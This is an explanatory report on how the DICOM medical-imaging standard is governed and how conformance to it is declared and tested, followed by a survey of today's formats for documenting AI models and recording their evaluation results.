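Competitors who meet to write a standard could also use the meeting to fix prices or shut out a rival, which antitrust law forbids. The committee therefore bans all commercial topics from its meetings and limits discussion to "technical, engineering and safety factors". Members may not discuss prices, sales quotas, market shares, warranties or license terms, and they may not divide up customers or plan a boycott.

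The ban also covers adoption of the standard. Because DICOM is voluntary, members are not allowed to agree to follow it, or even to discuss when their products will start to conform.

Other rules make it harder to evade the ban. Members may not speak off the record or hold informal sessions after a meeting ends. The minutes must give the reasons for each action, and NEMA's lawyers review them. Staff remind members of the rules when a meeting opens, and in 2022 the reminder at WG-06 also covered the video call's chat.

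The ban on discussing release dates makes a new feature riskier to build. If the committee adds a new type of image, a scanner that produces it is of little use to a hospital until the hospital's archive can store it, and the archive's maker has little reason to add support before such scanners exist. Both companies sit on the committee but cannot coordinate their plans there. A work item can record that companies are interested, and a trial lets them test prototypes, but neither commits anyone to sell a product. The committee can produce a good specification and still have to rely on customers to ask for it, as it did in the early 1990s.

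The 1998 procedures also had a section of rules for physicians, which kept disputes between medical specialties out of meetings. Specialties compete over who should perform a type of scan, who should interpret it and who should bill the patient. The 2020 edition no longer has this section.

### Patents

A company could also gain control of part of the standard through a patent. Suppose company A has patented an image compression method, and the committee makes it a required part of DICOM. Every other manufacturer would then need A's permission to conform, and A could refuse its rivals or charge them heavily.

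Each member of the DICOM committee signs a declaration about patents that a product must use to conform to the standard. The member promises either to license such patents for free, to license them on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, or not to enforce them. The promise covers patents that the member has not disclosed or does not know about. However, a member can withhold its license from a company that refuses to license its own essential patents on similar terms.

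Members must also tell the secretariat about any relevant patent they know of and which part of the standard it affects. They do not have to search their records for others. The committee recognizes that the engineers who attend may not know what patents their employers hold, and large companies would find it hard to check their whole portfolio against a text that keeps changing.

The policy binds only members, so a company that has never joined could own an essential patent and charge whatever it liked. The procedures do not define a "reasonable" price, and the antitrust rules stop members from discussing license terms at meetings. The committee may therefore have to choose a technology without knowing what it will cost to use.

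The procedures are also inconsistent about refusals to license a patent. A patent holder can use a disclosure statement to announce, before the committee approves the text, that it will not grant a license, but the declaration that every member signs has no such option. An early refusal would at least give the committee time to write the requirement differently.

### Speed and participation

These rules make it hard for one company to take over the standard. Each company has only one or two votes among several dozen, has promised to license its essential patents, and has to persuade its competitors on technical grounds. The rules do less to stop producers as a group from getting what they want, since that depends on whether users take part.

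The process is slow mostly because drafting and revising take so long. Even at their old lengths, the official public comment and ballot periods came to 94 days, while Supplement 236 took about 1,000 days. A supplement can move faster when its text is nearly ready. WG-06 approved an update to DICOM's security rules for public comment in June 2022 and for a ballot that September, and the JIRA report listed it as finished by the following March.

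Some work never produces a usable text. In August 2024, WG-06 cancelled five supplements on radiation therapy at the request of the group writing them, according to its minutes (DICOM WG-06, 2024). They belonged to work item 2007-06-B, whose number suggests the committee approved it 17 years earlier. Part of the problem is that few people do the work. Reports to the full committee in December 2022 described seven of the 34 working groups as dormant. Clunie, who also edits the standard, chairs or co-chairs five groups.

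The dues are modest for a large manufacturer, but start-ups and multinationals outside MITA pay the same $9,850. Staff time probably costs more. WG-06 meets for five working weeks a year, usually at NEMA's headquarters near Washington, though people can join remotely. Twelve voting organizations attended in January 2025. Eight were companies, including two small consulting and publishing firms, and two were trade associations. The only users were Cincinnati Children's Hospital, whose representative attended every day, and the ACR, whose representative attended for one day.

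Attendance at the full committee is similarly uneven. Nineteen of the 57 voting representatives came to the December 2022 meeting, and 15 of those 19 represented companies or trade associations. The absentees included the European Society of Radiology, the FDA and the Radiological Society of North America, even though the meeting was in Chicago during the week of the latter's annual conference there. Two years earlier, the working group on X-ray imaging had told the committee that it needed more physicians. Professional bodies can have up to three seats each, but that does not help much if their representatives have no time to attend.

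An organization can take part without paying for any of this. Anyone can read the standard for free, comment on drafts or ask to attend as an observer. Some smaller participants rely on a national representative to vote for them. In *DICOM Ballot CPack-99*, a message about a packet of corrections, Hazam asked Canada's medical imaging community for its views and warned that Canada would abstain if nobody replied.

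Winkler's work on Supplement 236 shows that a small organization can get its own addition into the standard if it can spare someone for nearly three years. The Austrian user group joined the committee in December 2020, and Winkler brought the supplement to WG-06 as a non-voting observer. But a small organization is much less likely to have anyone free to check the dozens of changes that other members propose in the meantime.

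## How is conformance to DICOM declared and tested?

For conformance, DICOM prescribes only a statement from the manufacturer and contains no tests. The conformance part of DICOM also doesn't specify which optional features a given type of device should have. A hospital that buys a "DICOM-compliant" scanner is therefore relying on the manufacturer's word, unless the hospital or someone else has tested it.

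A society of radiologists paid for a shared test partner in the early 1990s, and manufacturers later began meeting every year to test their products against one another. Programmers released free software for checking files. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national network of hospitals, wrote its own test and required products to pass it before purchase.

### Comparing two conformance statements

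Each DICOM service, such as storing an image or looking up a patient, has two roles. The *service class user* requests the service and the *service class provider* performs it. Larobina compares these roles to the client and server in computer networks. When a scanner sends an image to an archive, the scanner is the user because it requests the storage.

Suppose a hospital wants a new CT scanner to send images to an archive it already owns. Its engineer looks up the same services in both conformance statements. In simplified form, the entries might be:

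| Service | Scanner | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Store CT images | User | Provider |
| Confirm safe storage | User | Not supported |
| Supply a list of scheduled patients | User | Not supported |
| Find and retrieve old images | Not supported | Provider |

The two products are compatible for storing CT images because one can send them and the other can receive them. If the engineer had compared two scanners, both entries would probably have read "user", and neither could have received the other's images.

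The archive doesn't support the confirmation service, called storage commitment. With this service, an archive formally takes responsibility for a set of images, and the scanner can then delete its own copies. Staff will instead have to check that the images arrived before they clear the scanner's disk. The archive also doesn't supply a worklist, the list of scheduled patients that saves staff from retyping names and birth dates at the scanner. The radiology department's scheduling system may supply one, so the engineer needs a third conformance statement, for that system.

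The products also need a common encoding, such as the same compression method. When they connect, they automatically repeat part of the engineer's comparison by negotiating which service to use, which role each will play and how to encode the data. The scanner sends data only after this negotiation.

Real statements are much longer than this table. The Lithuanian software company MedDream (2025) wrote 69 pages for a program that captures images, fetches worklists and sends the results to an archive. The number of statements also grows with each release. Agfa HealthCare's *Popular Modules, Services & Solutions* lists separate statements for five versions of one product, 8.0 through 8.4.

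Even a careful comparison can miss an important gap, because DICOM requires some data elements to be present but allows them to be empty. One of these is the accession number, which links a scan to the physician's order. If a scanner leaves it blank, the image is still valid and the archive can accept it, but nobody will know which order the image belongs to. The hospital will usually discover this only by sending an image and checking what arrives.

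### The Central Test Node

In the early 1990s, manufacturers wanted to demonstrate DICOM at the annual meeting of RSNA, the radiologists' society, but most of their software was new. RSNA hired the Mallinckrodt Institute of Radiology in St. Louis to write a program that every company could test against, and RSNA and the institute both paid for the work. *DICOM shareware* (Moore, Beecher and Hoffman, 1994) describes this program, the Central Test Node. At the 1993 meeting, it exchanged data with the systems of 20 vendors in demonstrations of sending, storing, displaying and printing images.

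Twenty companies that all wanted to test with one another would have to arrange 190 pairings (20 × 19 / 2), but testing with a common program takes only one session per company. *Observations on DICOM demonstrations at the RSNA annual meetings* (1996) gives this saving as a goal of the early demonstrations. However, passing showed only that a product could communicate with the common program. Two products could both pass and still fail to communicate with each other, for instance because they used different optional features.

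The test node could also be wrong. Moore and colleagues thanked the vendors for being "very patient with our mistakes" and for suggesting corrections, so the vendors were in effect also checking the node. Europe's standards body, CEN, had OFFIS, an institute in Oldenburg, Germany, build a second test node for the same meeting. According to OFFIS, it also worked with around 20 vendors' systems. The second node was a useful check, but the two programs were not fully independent because OFFIS had started from an early version of Mallinckrodt's networking code.

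*Observations on DICOM demonstrations*, which the St. Louis group wrote after four years of this work, reports that implementers had trouble with the titles machines use to identify themselves on a network, with generating unique identifiers, and with querying for stored images. Some differences between implementations were legitimate. For example, a program may propose every service in the standard when it opens a connection and then use only one. The group recorded vendors' messages at the 1995 meeting to see what each vendor had chosen to do.

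Hospitals also used the test node. The Bowman Gray School of Medicine in North Carolina was buying workstations for a telemedicine trial and worried that they would be less compatible than advertised. Chimiak (1996), in *Preliminary DICOM acceptance testing using the central test node*, reports that the school would accept the workstations only after a satisfactory test with the node in St. Louis. Engineers at both ends exchanged images without leaving their own hospitals. The workstations also filed the incoming images in their clinical database automatically, which was more than the school had expected. A buyer could get an independent test cheaply because RSNA had already paid for the software.

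### Connectathons

Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), an initiative sponsored by RSNA and HIMSS, a society for health information systems, narrows the options that DICOM leaves open by publishing *profiles*. Each profile specifies how to use existing standards for one practical task and what each type of system, or *actor*, must do. For example, the profile for scheduled scans requires a scanner to fetch the patient's details from a worklist and store its images in an archive. A hospital learns much more from a company's claim to support this profile than from a claim to support DICOM alone.

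Since 2001 IHE has run Connectathons, where engineers from competing companies test their systems together, usually for most of a week in one room. Software called Gazelle assigns each system a set of tests and lists possible partners, and the engineers arrange each test with a partner in person. According to IHE, a system normally has to complete each test with three partners from other companies, on the assumption that a company can make its own products work together without the event. If only one or two suitable partners attend, the system must succeed with all of them, and if none attend, it can't be tested.

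Both partners in a test have to complete every step. Because it's often unclear who caused a failure, neither partner gets credit if one fails, even when the fault is obvious. They can fix the problem and try again, or look for other partners. Volunteer monitors who don't work for vendors inspect the screens and logs and grade each test. In the evenings, managers decide which systems have done enough to pass.

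Vendors bear most of the cost of a connectathon. They had to sign a contract and pay in advance for the 2019 North American event, according to IHE's *Past connectathons*. IHE also warns that a company will struggle if it sends only one engineer. Monitors donate their time, which keeps the price down.

By its own count, IHE has held 89 Connectathons, involving 899 companies and 207 profiles. At the 2025 European Connectathon, according to IHE-Europe, 48 vendors brought 52 systems and ran 2,081 tests, and 43 monitors verified 1,663 of them. The remaining fifth did not necessarily fail, since engineers abandon some tests and monitors run out of time for others. Wu (2026), in *IHE Newsletter*, reports that the 2026 Brussels event was larger, with 52 vendors, 68 systems, 64 profiles and more than 2,200 tests. These figures cover health records, laboratory results and much else besides images,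 so only some of the tests involve DICOM. The DICOM working group on pathology also sponsors a Connectathon with IHE, according to *Maintaining and broadening DICOM adoption in digital pathology* (2025).

A pass is good evidence that a company's engineers can make a system work with three competitors' systems, but weaker evidence about the product a hospital is buying. IHE publishes results by company, without naming the product or version. Most companies bring their systems on laptops, and engineers may change the software during the week until it passes. IHE-Europe recommends the event for the last stages of software development. Managers enter the grades by hand, and their message to participants, *Connectathon Results Posted in Gazelle Test Management*, says "we might have pushed the wrong button" and asks companies to check.

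IHE never publishes failures. A 2007 notice, *Final Reminders for Connectathon Participants*, set a non-disclosure rule that barred companies from revealing a competitor's failure. A system that did not finish would be left out of the results as though it had "never registered". A buyer therefore can't tell whether a company missing from the results failed or did not take part. The secrecy encourages companies to bring unfinished software, which benefits most from testing. They would be much less willing to test it alongside competitors who could use a failure in a sales pitch. Testing can also expose faults in the profiles themselves, which may not show up until several developers have interpreted the same text.

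Much like DICOM, IHE relies on manufacturers to declare what their products support. A company can publish an *integration statement* listing the profiles that a given release supports, without having attended a Connectathon. IHE tells companies in its *Connectathon Results* that it is not a certifying body and that they should not describe a pass as "certification" or "validation".

### Free toolkits and file validators

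OFFIS kept developing the European test node after the demonstrations, rewrote much of it and renamed it DCMTK in 1996. It became a free code library for reading, writing and sending DICOM files, and was used in IHE's early testing. OFFIS also sells other DICOM software built on it. Larobina credits DCMTK and two later libraries, dcm4che and pydicom, with helping the standard to spread. A small company or research group could download working code instead of interpreting thousands of pages of the standard or buying a toolkit from a company such as Merge. Products built on the same code are also likely to share an interpretation of any ambiguous passage, even if that interpretation is wrong.

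Validators are programs that compare a file with the standard's rules. *Reengineering Workflow for Curation of DICOM Datasets* (Bennett, Smith and colleagues, 2018) describes dciodvfy as perhaps the best known validator. This free program reads one file and prints a list of errors and warnings. Bennett and colleagues found the output long and cumbersome, and interpreting it requires knowledge of DICOM.

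Their own work shows that checking files one at a time can miss errors. They prepare scans for The Cancer Imaging Archive, which makes them public for research. In one of its older collections, covering more than 1,000 patients, someone trying to remove identifying details had accidentally given every slice of a scan its own "frame of reference". Software uses this identifier to recognize slices that belong to the same space and can be stacked into a volume. Each slice had an identifier, as it should, so the error was visible only when someone compared the slices with one another. It caused no trouble for years because early users ignored the spatial information and assumed that the slices formed a volume. Then researchers with newer workstations downloaded the scans and could not analyze them. The archive's staff had to write a program that searched the whole collection and replaced the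 identifiers.

A validator won't detect a well-formed value that is false, either. The VA found that images from one of its sites gave the hospital's name as "Your Institution", apparently because nobody had replaced the placeholder when setting up the machine.

### The Department of Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) connected scanners and archives to its hospital information system, VistA, earlier than almost anyone. According to its *Joint VA / DoD DICOM Conformance Requirements for Digital Acquisition Modalities* (2024), it soon found that the accession number and other identifying details were often missing from images or in the wrong place, such as the comments. Some devices also cut off long patient names. The VA therefore began writing its own list of device requirements in 1997. It notes that the list should be redundant because it in effect repeats the DICOM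 standard.

It requires devices to fill in certain data elements that DICOM allows to be empty, including the accession number and the patient's name. It also requires them to show the operator enough information to choose the right patient, and then ask for a second confirmation, because some early devices had made it easy to attach a scan to the wrong person.

Common requirements for connecting equipment to VistA existed, but the VA's inspector general found that its facilities were still buying equipment that did not meet them. In *VISTA Diagnostic Imaging Modality and PACS Interface Conformance Requirements* (1999), the Veterans Health Administration's leadership ordered every facility to include interface requirements in its purchases. The current requirements are meant to go into every purchase order for imaging equipment at both the VA and the military's Defense Health Agency.

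Before the VA buys a new type of device, the manufacturer has to connect it over the internet to a VA test system that acts as both worklist and archive. The operator requests scheduled patients in several ways, including by name, ID number and a short code that VA staff use. The device then creates images containing the details it received and sends them back, and a tester checks whether the details are complete, correct and in the right fields. The checklist has 21 entries, two of them optional, and includes whether the device can handle a patient who has only a single name and whether it tries again after a transmission fails.

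The department runs the test system at public expense, and manufacturers supply the equipment and the staff to operate it. A manufacturer that passes can sell to a very large customer, whose VistA system held more than 20 billion DICOM objects in 2024, most of them presumably images.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) names the products that pass its tests, often with the software version, in *VistA Imaging Approved DICOM Modality Interfaces* (2026). Other hospitals can consult the list without paying for their own tests. This makes it more useful to a buyer than the Connectathon results, but the department warns that the list is not an endorsement and doesn't show how well a product will work in practice. Each VA facility must separately review a device's image quality before using it on patients. Footnotes to some entries record gaps, such as a device with no worklist or one on which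 the VA did not test storage commitment.

Any such list goes out of date as software changes. The VA's notes to the list require a new test whenever a manufacturer revises a device's software. The 2024 requirements are more lenient, requiring a new test after a major revision of the conformance statement, such as from version 1.4 to 2.0, but not after a minor one that leaves the DICOM features unchanged. If several models share one conformance statement, the VA tests one and treats the rest as having passed. This saves a lot of work, but the manufacturer's own document then partly determines what the VA tests. An accidental software fault does not itself lead to a major revision of that document, so it would not trigger a new test under the 2024 requirements.

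The Defense Health Agency shares the requirements but has not yet established a testing procedure. Its hospitals depend on the same declarations as other buyers, except where the VA has already tested the product.

### How many products did what the VA asked?

In early 1999 the VA invited manufacturers to a workshop and then polled them on when their products would meet its requirements, which were due to take effect that July. Diagnostic Imaging's *VA pushes vendors to support DICOM* (1999) reported that manufacturers expected 85% of devices to supply critical fields such as the accession number by July, and 66% to support worklists, but only 25% of nuclear medicine devices to do the latter. Only 37% of vendors expected to support storage commitment by the following January, and 30% expected that by the end of the year they would support a service for reporting what the scanner had done.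 These numbers are forecasts by companies that wanted to keep selling to the VA. Herman Oosterwijk, who wrote the article, had also written the requirements.

The department's own experience was worse. In December 1999 it reported that roughly three-fourths of the imaging devices it had connected did not support the accession number, although this had been part of the standard for ten years (presumably counting from the ACR-NEMA version of 1988). The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because the poll probably covered products for sale and the VA was describing machines it already had. But they show that in DICOM's first decade a product could conform to the standard and still be far from usable.

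Many manufacturers protested that they could not meet the deadline, and the VA relaxed some requirements to fit their schedules. Storage commitment and the reporting service were optional by 2002 and did not become mandatory until January 2023, more than twenty years later, even though the VA is one of the largest buyers of imaging equipment in the world. The VA still makes some exceptions. *How To Integrate With the VA VistA PACS*, an account of the process by the consultancy Innolitics, describes putting off work on the reporting service and then learning from the VA's reviewer that its device did not need it. That is sensible for a small instrument, and the VA acknowledges in its requirements that the rule is meant mainly for large ones.

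### More recent evidence

Basic image exchange has become routine since then, and the departures from the standard that researchers now report tend to involve newer or more specialized data. In *Toward uniform implementation of parametric map Digital Imaging and Communication in Medicine*, Malyarenko, Fedorov and colleagues (2017) studied maps of how freely water moves through tissue, which cancer researchers calculate from magnetic resonance scans. They gave ten sites the same phantom scans, made on Siemens, General Electric and Philips machines, and asked each site to produce the maps.

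The calculation requires the b-value, a number that describes how strongly the scanner was set to respond to moving water. Siemens and General Electric had stored it in nonstandard fields. Philips had used the standard ones, yet three sites had to ask for help reading the Philips files, perhaps because their software was designed around the other makers' practices. DICOM had offered a special file type for such maps since 2014, but all ten sites saved theirs as ordinary magnetic resonance images. Three programs recorded no usable scale for the numbers in at least some of their maps, and a fourth recorded the scale inverted.

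Once the central laboratory had corrected the scales, the sites' results agreed closely with one another and with the known properties of the phantom. Someone working from the files alone could have been wrong by a factor of ten or more. The study led the DICOM committee to add terms for describing these calculations, and the researchers helped test free software for converting older maps.

Bennett and colleagues give several reasons why files submitted to the cancer archive often break DICOM's rules. Researchers alter files with improvised scripts, and hospitals remove patient details without checking whether they have damaged the rest of the file. Other faults cause no trouble until files move from one manufacturer's products to another's. *Bridging Gaps in Standards for the Secondary Use of Health Data* (2026) found that some institutions still label their files inconsistently or incompletely,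 and that manufacturers' custom additions can reduce compatibility between sites. None of this research sampled products at random, so it can't provide an overall rate of non-conformance. Research archives also attract unusual files, so a radiologist reading ordinary CT scans will encounter fewer problems than archive staff do.

Eye care is further behind in conforming to DICOM. A DICOM working group began developing standards for it in 1998, but *Feasibility of cross-vendor linkage of ophthalmic images with electronic health record data* (2024) still describes device makers' compliance as low. According to *Ocular Imaging Challenges, Current State, and a Path to Interoperability* (2024), even devices sold as "DICOM-compliant" may not release the raw data that would be most useful. The FDA does not require eye-imaging devices to follow the standard, but since 2022 manufacturers have been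 able to declare conformance as part of meeting the agency's requirements. The American Academy of Ophthalmology has started collecting manufacturers' conformance statements on its website so that buyers can find them.

### The argument over self-declaration

Larobina blames many of DICOM's early problems on voluntary declarations of conformance, which let manufacturers' products diverge until systems that should have worked together did not. He argues that an easy way to check compliance would have helped, and would have helped more as the standard grew more complex.

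Manufacturers have long argued that self-declaration has worked well and that certification would add cost without adding value. Clunie reports this view in *Will Certification Kill the IHE Connectathon?* (2012) and partly shares it. Drawing on experience on both sides of the market, Clunie doubted that certification was necessary or sufficient, unless the testing was so thorough as to be impractical, but admitted having no real evidence either way.

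IHE's American branch planned to add certification to its 2013 Connectathon. ICSA Labs, a division of Verizon, would send its own inspectors and charge $1,500 per actor, sold in packs of five. Clunie guessed that IHE wanted to stay relevant to a federal program for electronic health records that already relied on certification. The price was low enough to tempt product managers. Clunie feared that companies that needed the certificate would see little reason to pay for a Connectathon as well, and that experienced monitors might prefer to do the same work for wages. Engineers would then lose the one place where competitors fixed problems together. Clunie preferred to certify the Connectathon's own results. The fear was reasonable but has not come true, at least in Europe, where attendance was still growing in 2026.

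The case for self-declaration is strongest for DICOM's first years. In 1993 nobody had a mature conformance test, and Mallinckrodt's programmers were still correcting theirs with the vendors' help. Requiring products to pass such a test would have delayed them and built the test's mistakes into them. Self-declaration let a company start with a single service, describe it honestly and add more later. This probably made manufacturers more willing to adopt the standard, though no one can know how they would have responded to compulsory certification.

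Manufacturers saved the cost of certification, but others paid to deal with the divergence. The VA built a test system, the cancer archive hired people to repair files, and hospitals paid engineers to make mismatched machines work together. Large buyers could afford this and had enough purchasing power to get faults fixed. A small clinic has neither the money nor the purchasing power, so it has to hope that someone else has tested the product it wants.

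Declarations seem to have worked best where manufacturers expected customers to check them. Radiology departments had to combine machines from several companies every day, and some refused to pay for equipment that failed a test. Low cost can't fully explain DICOM's success, because makers of eye-care equipment have had the same low-cost option for more than twenty years and many have not taken it up.

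## What formats for AI model documentation and evaluation records exist today?

AI developers have no common equivalent of the DICOM conformance statement. They and others have produced about ten formats, most of them since 2024. Some describe a model, and others record or describe a test. Frontier developers mostly publish long prose reports, which software can't check. The largest collection of results in a checkable format consists mostly of numbers that other people copied from research papers.

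### Model cards and system cards

Much of today's model documentation follows the *model card*, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a document covering a model's characteristics, intended uses and performance across demographic groups. The card for a speech recognizer, for example, might give separate error rates for men and women. Other researchers have proposed similar documents for datasets and whole AI systems.

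Anyone can publish a model card without a central body's approval, which Reuel and colleagues say helped the idea spread, but nobody enforces a list of fields. Bordes and colleagues also object that model cards include performance figures but have no structured place to record how the developer obtained them.

Frontier developers' versions have become much longer. OpenAI and Anthropic publish *system cards* with their major models, covering safeguards and safety tests as well as the model itself. A system card has room to explain an unusual test in detail, unlike a form with short fields. But each developer decides which tests to include and how to describe them, so anyone comparing two companies has to read both documents and match the tests by hand.

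### The EU's documentation form

The European Union has specified the fields for model documentation in more detail. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a voluntary way to comply, and its transparency chapter includes a documentation form. According to The Decoder, 13 independent experts wrote the code, with comments from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model developers.

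The *Model Documentation Form* has fields for the model's name, release dates, architecture, license and intended uses. Other fields cover how the developer trained the model, where the data came from, and how much computation and energy training used. The form marks each field for one or more of three recipients: the EU's AI Office, national authorities, and "downstream providers", the companies that build the model into their own products. Developers must give downstream providers their part without being asked. The authorities receive theirs only when the AI Office requests specific items, and confidentiality rules then protect trade secrets.

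The amount of detail a developer gives on sensitive questions depends on the recipient. If a model has 730 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the developer gives the AI Office that figure but tells national authorities and downstream providers only that it falls between 500 billion and one trillion, one of eight ranges on the form. For training computation, the AI Office gets two significant figures, national authorities get the order of magnitude, and downstream providers get nothing.

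The form has no field for evaluation results, so a company could not use completed forms to compare the scores of two ordinary products. The closest entries concern the size of the testing data and whether the developer makes its evaluation code available. A separate chapter of the code covers safety and security for the most advanced models.

The form is also a text document, not a schema. Software could check the numbers and ticked boxes, but many answers are free text, with recommended lengths from 20 words for the architecture to 400 for the training process. Companies that sign the code commit to keeping this documentation. The completed forms are meant for authorities and customers, so outsiders can't easily see how well developers fill them in.

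### NIST's draft standard

In the US, NIST is drafting a documentation standard that it plans to hand over to other bodies. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) proposed one template for datasets and another for models. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, July 2026) expanded the outline into a full draft. The model template has eight main fields: identification, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance.

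The 2025 outline recommended that developers fill in all eight. The 2026 draft requires only identification, recommends governance, and makes the other six, including evaluation, optional. A developer could identify a model, leave out every test result and still conform to the basic template.

The template is loose because it has to suit every kind of AI model. Anyone can tighten it by writing a *profile*, which may add fields or make optional ones required but may not relax the basic rules. For example, Amironesei and Dunietz expect that a profile for medical datasets would require a privacy policy, while one for astronomical images would not. IHE's profiles narrow DICOM's options similarly. The draft includes a default profile for models that recommends describing test methods and results but leaves tests by outsiders and measures of statistical uncertainty optional.

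Amironesei and Dunietz advise organizations to publish a human-readable version and a machine-readable one, but they do not define a file format, so a conforming document could be a PDF or a structured data file. Two developers could follow the template and still produce files that need different software, much as two companies could follow the ACR-NEMA standard and sell incompatible networks.

The draft also covers less than what most customers use. It defines a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes filters that screen the model's answers. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the advocacy group urged NIST to give clearer guidance on documenting whole systems. The 2026 draft still leaves them out. NIST's reasons are that the practice is less mature and that it has found no principled way to include only some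 components. That is reasonable for a standard that needs consensus, but a chatbot's behavior also depends on its filters and instructions.

NIST took comments until September 16, 2026, and said the next revision may be final. The text will then go to the committee that represents the US in international work on AI standards. NIST does not expect to maintain it afterward. International standards of this kind typically take 24 to 36 months, so this one may not be ready until about 2029. NIST (2025) describes its companion draft on AI testing as a framework for choosing suitable tests, so that draft will not supply a format for test results.

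### The SPDX AI bill of materials

Software companies keep lists of the components in their programs, called software bills of materials, so they can tell which products contain a component when someone finds a security flaw in it. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, is one of the standard file formats for these lists. Version 3.0, released in April 2024, added fields for AI models and datasets.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) describes how a working group wrote the standard. From 2021 the group met online every week, and anyone could join. By May 2024 it had held 82 meetings with 92 participants, including researchers, developers, product managers and lawyers, but only 20 had attended more than six times. As in the DICOM committee, a small part of the membership probably did most of the work.

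The group considered 103 fields and settled on 36. Of these, 20 describe models and 18 describe datasets, so a few presumably serve both. The model fields cover its identity, version, license, architecture, training, evaluation metrics and known limitations. Only five fields are required for a model and six for a dataset, because the group put adoption ahead of completeness and chose information that real projects were likely to have. It then spent a year collecting comments on two trial versions and accepted 16 of the 20 changes proposed for the AI parts.

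Software can read an SPDX file and check its structure, which is a clear advantage over a system card. In a trial at a multinational company, Rajbahadur and colleagues found that the file could also supply parts of a model card, which could save work. SPDX is most useful to companies that build products with other people's models. A developer that only sells access to its model over the internet ships no components, so it has less reason to publish a list of them. No frontier developer is known to publish one routinely.

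SPDX also has a rival, CycloneDX, which comes from the software security organization OWASP. US federal cybersecurity guidance refers to both formats, and Rajbahadur and colleagues acknowledge CycloneDX as a credible alternative for AI. A company that receives components from many suppliers may have to read both.

### What a test harness records

A harness can record the details of a test automatically because it sets up and runs the test. Inspect is a free harness from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. According to Batzner and colleagues, its log contains the task, the dataset, the model, the software versions, the settings, the scores, the times, and each question with the model's answer. If the model used tools, the log can include the tools available, the messages exchanged and the limits on the run. If another model graded the answers, the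 log can identify the grader and its instructions.

Inspect can save these details automatically, so testers probably already have at least some of the information missing from published results. Much of the problem is then getting them to release it, which is easier than persuading them to start recording it.

Releasing raw logs would not be enough, because each harness has its own layout, just as each CT scanner had its own tape format. HELM, from Stanford, stores a run in four required files and an optional fifth. Another common harness, lm-eval-harness, puts the scores for all tasks in one file and saves individual answers only if the tester chooses. The same model can also have several names. Inspect might record "openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini" for a model that the developer calls "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18".

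### Every Eval Ever

Batzner and colleagues wrote converters that turn the logs of all three harnesses into one format, called Every Eval Ever, and volunteers have written others for public leaderboards. Each record lists the source of the result, the model, the settings and the scores. An optional second file holds the individual questions and answers. The team received structured comments from about 40 researchers and informal comments from about 110 more.

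Few of the fields are required. A record must identify the model, the source and the software behind the result, but it can omit the temperature or answer-length limit. Stricter requirements would have excluded nearly everything already published. Contributors can't add top-level fields, but they can put other information in a section for additional details, somewhat as manufacturers add private data elements to DICOM files.

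Software checks every submission for required fields, correct data types and permitted values, and warns about likely duplicates. It can reject a score entered as a word but cannot detect that someone typed 87 instead of 78.

On May 4, 2026, the repository held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 tests. About 71% came through alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, and another 12% came from Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets. Google DeepMind was the source of 108 results. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the 27 sources that Batzner and colleagues list, although the repository contains many results for their models. Frontier developers have evidently not adopted the format for their own reporting, and the repository is this large because other people have collected what those developers publish.

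Batzner and colleagues roughly estimate that rerunning the tests would cost $220,000 to $370,000 at the prices of mid-range and expensive models. They assumed short questions and answers, so tests in which a model works for hours would cost much more. A shared repository can therefore save researchers a lot of money if they can trust its records.

The common format has not stopped the same model from being recorded under different names. The project's list of its most tested models counts "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 results, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604, as separate models. Someone searching for either spelling would miss about half the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro also appears twice because of a hyphen. DICOM avoids this problem for images by giving each one a unique identifier.

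### How the project handles disagreements

When two valid tests of the same model give different scores, the project keeps both and does not decide which is right. Accepted records never change, so a contributor corrects an error by submitting a new record, and the old one stays with a pointer to its replacement. If the source was faulty, the maintainers mark the record as retracted. Researchers who used the old number can still find it and see what went wrong.

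Batzner and colleagues describe a hypothetical leaderboard that tests an agent with an outdated harness. The agent's developers object, but another contributor wants to keep the original score as the public record of the time. The maintainers would leave the score in place, mark it as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the developers to submit a new result. Nobody had yet disputed an actual record. The procedure may be harder to follow once a company believes that a low score is driving customers away.

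Anyone can propose a change to the format itself. After an open discussion, the maintainers try to reach consensus. If they can't, they decide by majority and record any dissent. Maintainers are individuals who have earned the role through several contributions. Unlike a manufacturer with a vote on the DICOM committee, a frontier developer is not guaranteed a say, though its employees could take part like anyone else.

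### Describing the test itself

Bordes and colleagues at Meta designed the Eval Factsheet to document what a test measures and how well it does so, which a record of one run doesn't explain. Its 27 questions fall into five groups: who made the test and when, what it measures, what data it contains, how it works, and how reliable it is. Some answers are mandatory and others are recommended. Two tests of "reasoning" may measure quite different things, and their factsheets should show the difference. If a test uses a language model as the judge, the factsheet should also identify which kind of judge it is.

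Bordes and colleagues filled in factsheets for three well-known tests, covering image recognition, programming and conversation. These examples suggest that the questions suit varied tests, but they don't show whether busy test makers will answer them. Meta's name on the proposal does not commit the company to publishing factsheets with its models.

STREAM, the proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, covers a much narrower subject. Reuel and colleagues, in their comparison of 16 formats and tools, class it as a partial reporting framework with no schema for test runs. People must read a developer's report to judge whether it contains each recommended detail, as was done for three developers in the spring 2025 comparison. This takes skilled labor, but a reader can notice a vague explanation that a program would accept as a filled field.

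Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, combines existing records rather than adding another form to fill in. It takes test results from Every Eval Ever, model details from public catalogs, and test descriptions that a language model compiled from papers and websites. The team reviewed 52 papers and interviewed 12 people in technical and policy jobs to decide what to include. Many of the same people worked on Every Eval Ever, so the two projects are closer to a single effort than to competing ones.

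The project places each score in a hierarchy because one name can cover several tests. For example, a reader who sees that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH" can trace the figure to the advanced section of the version called MATH-500 and see that it measures accuracy.

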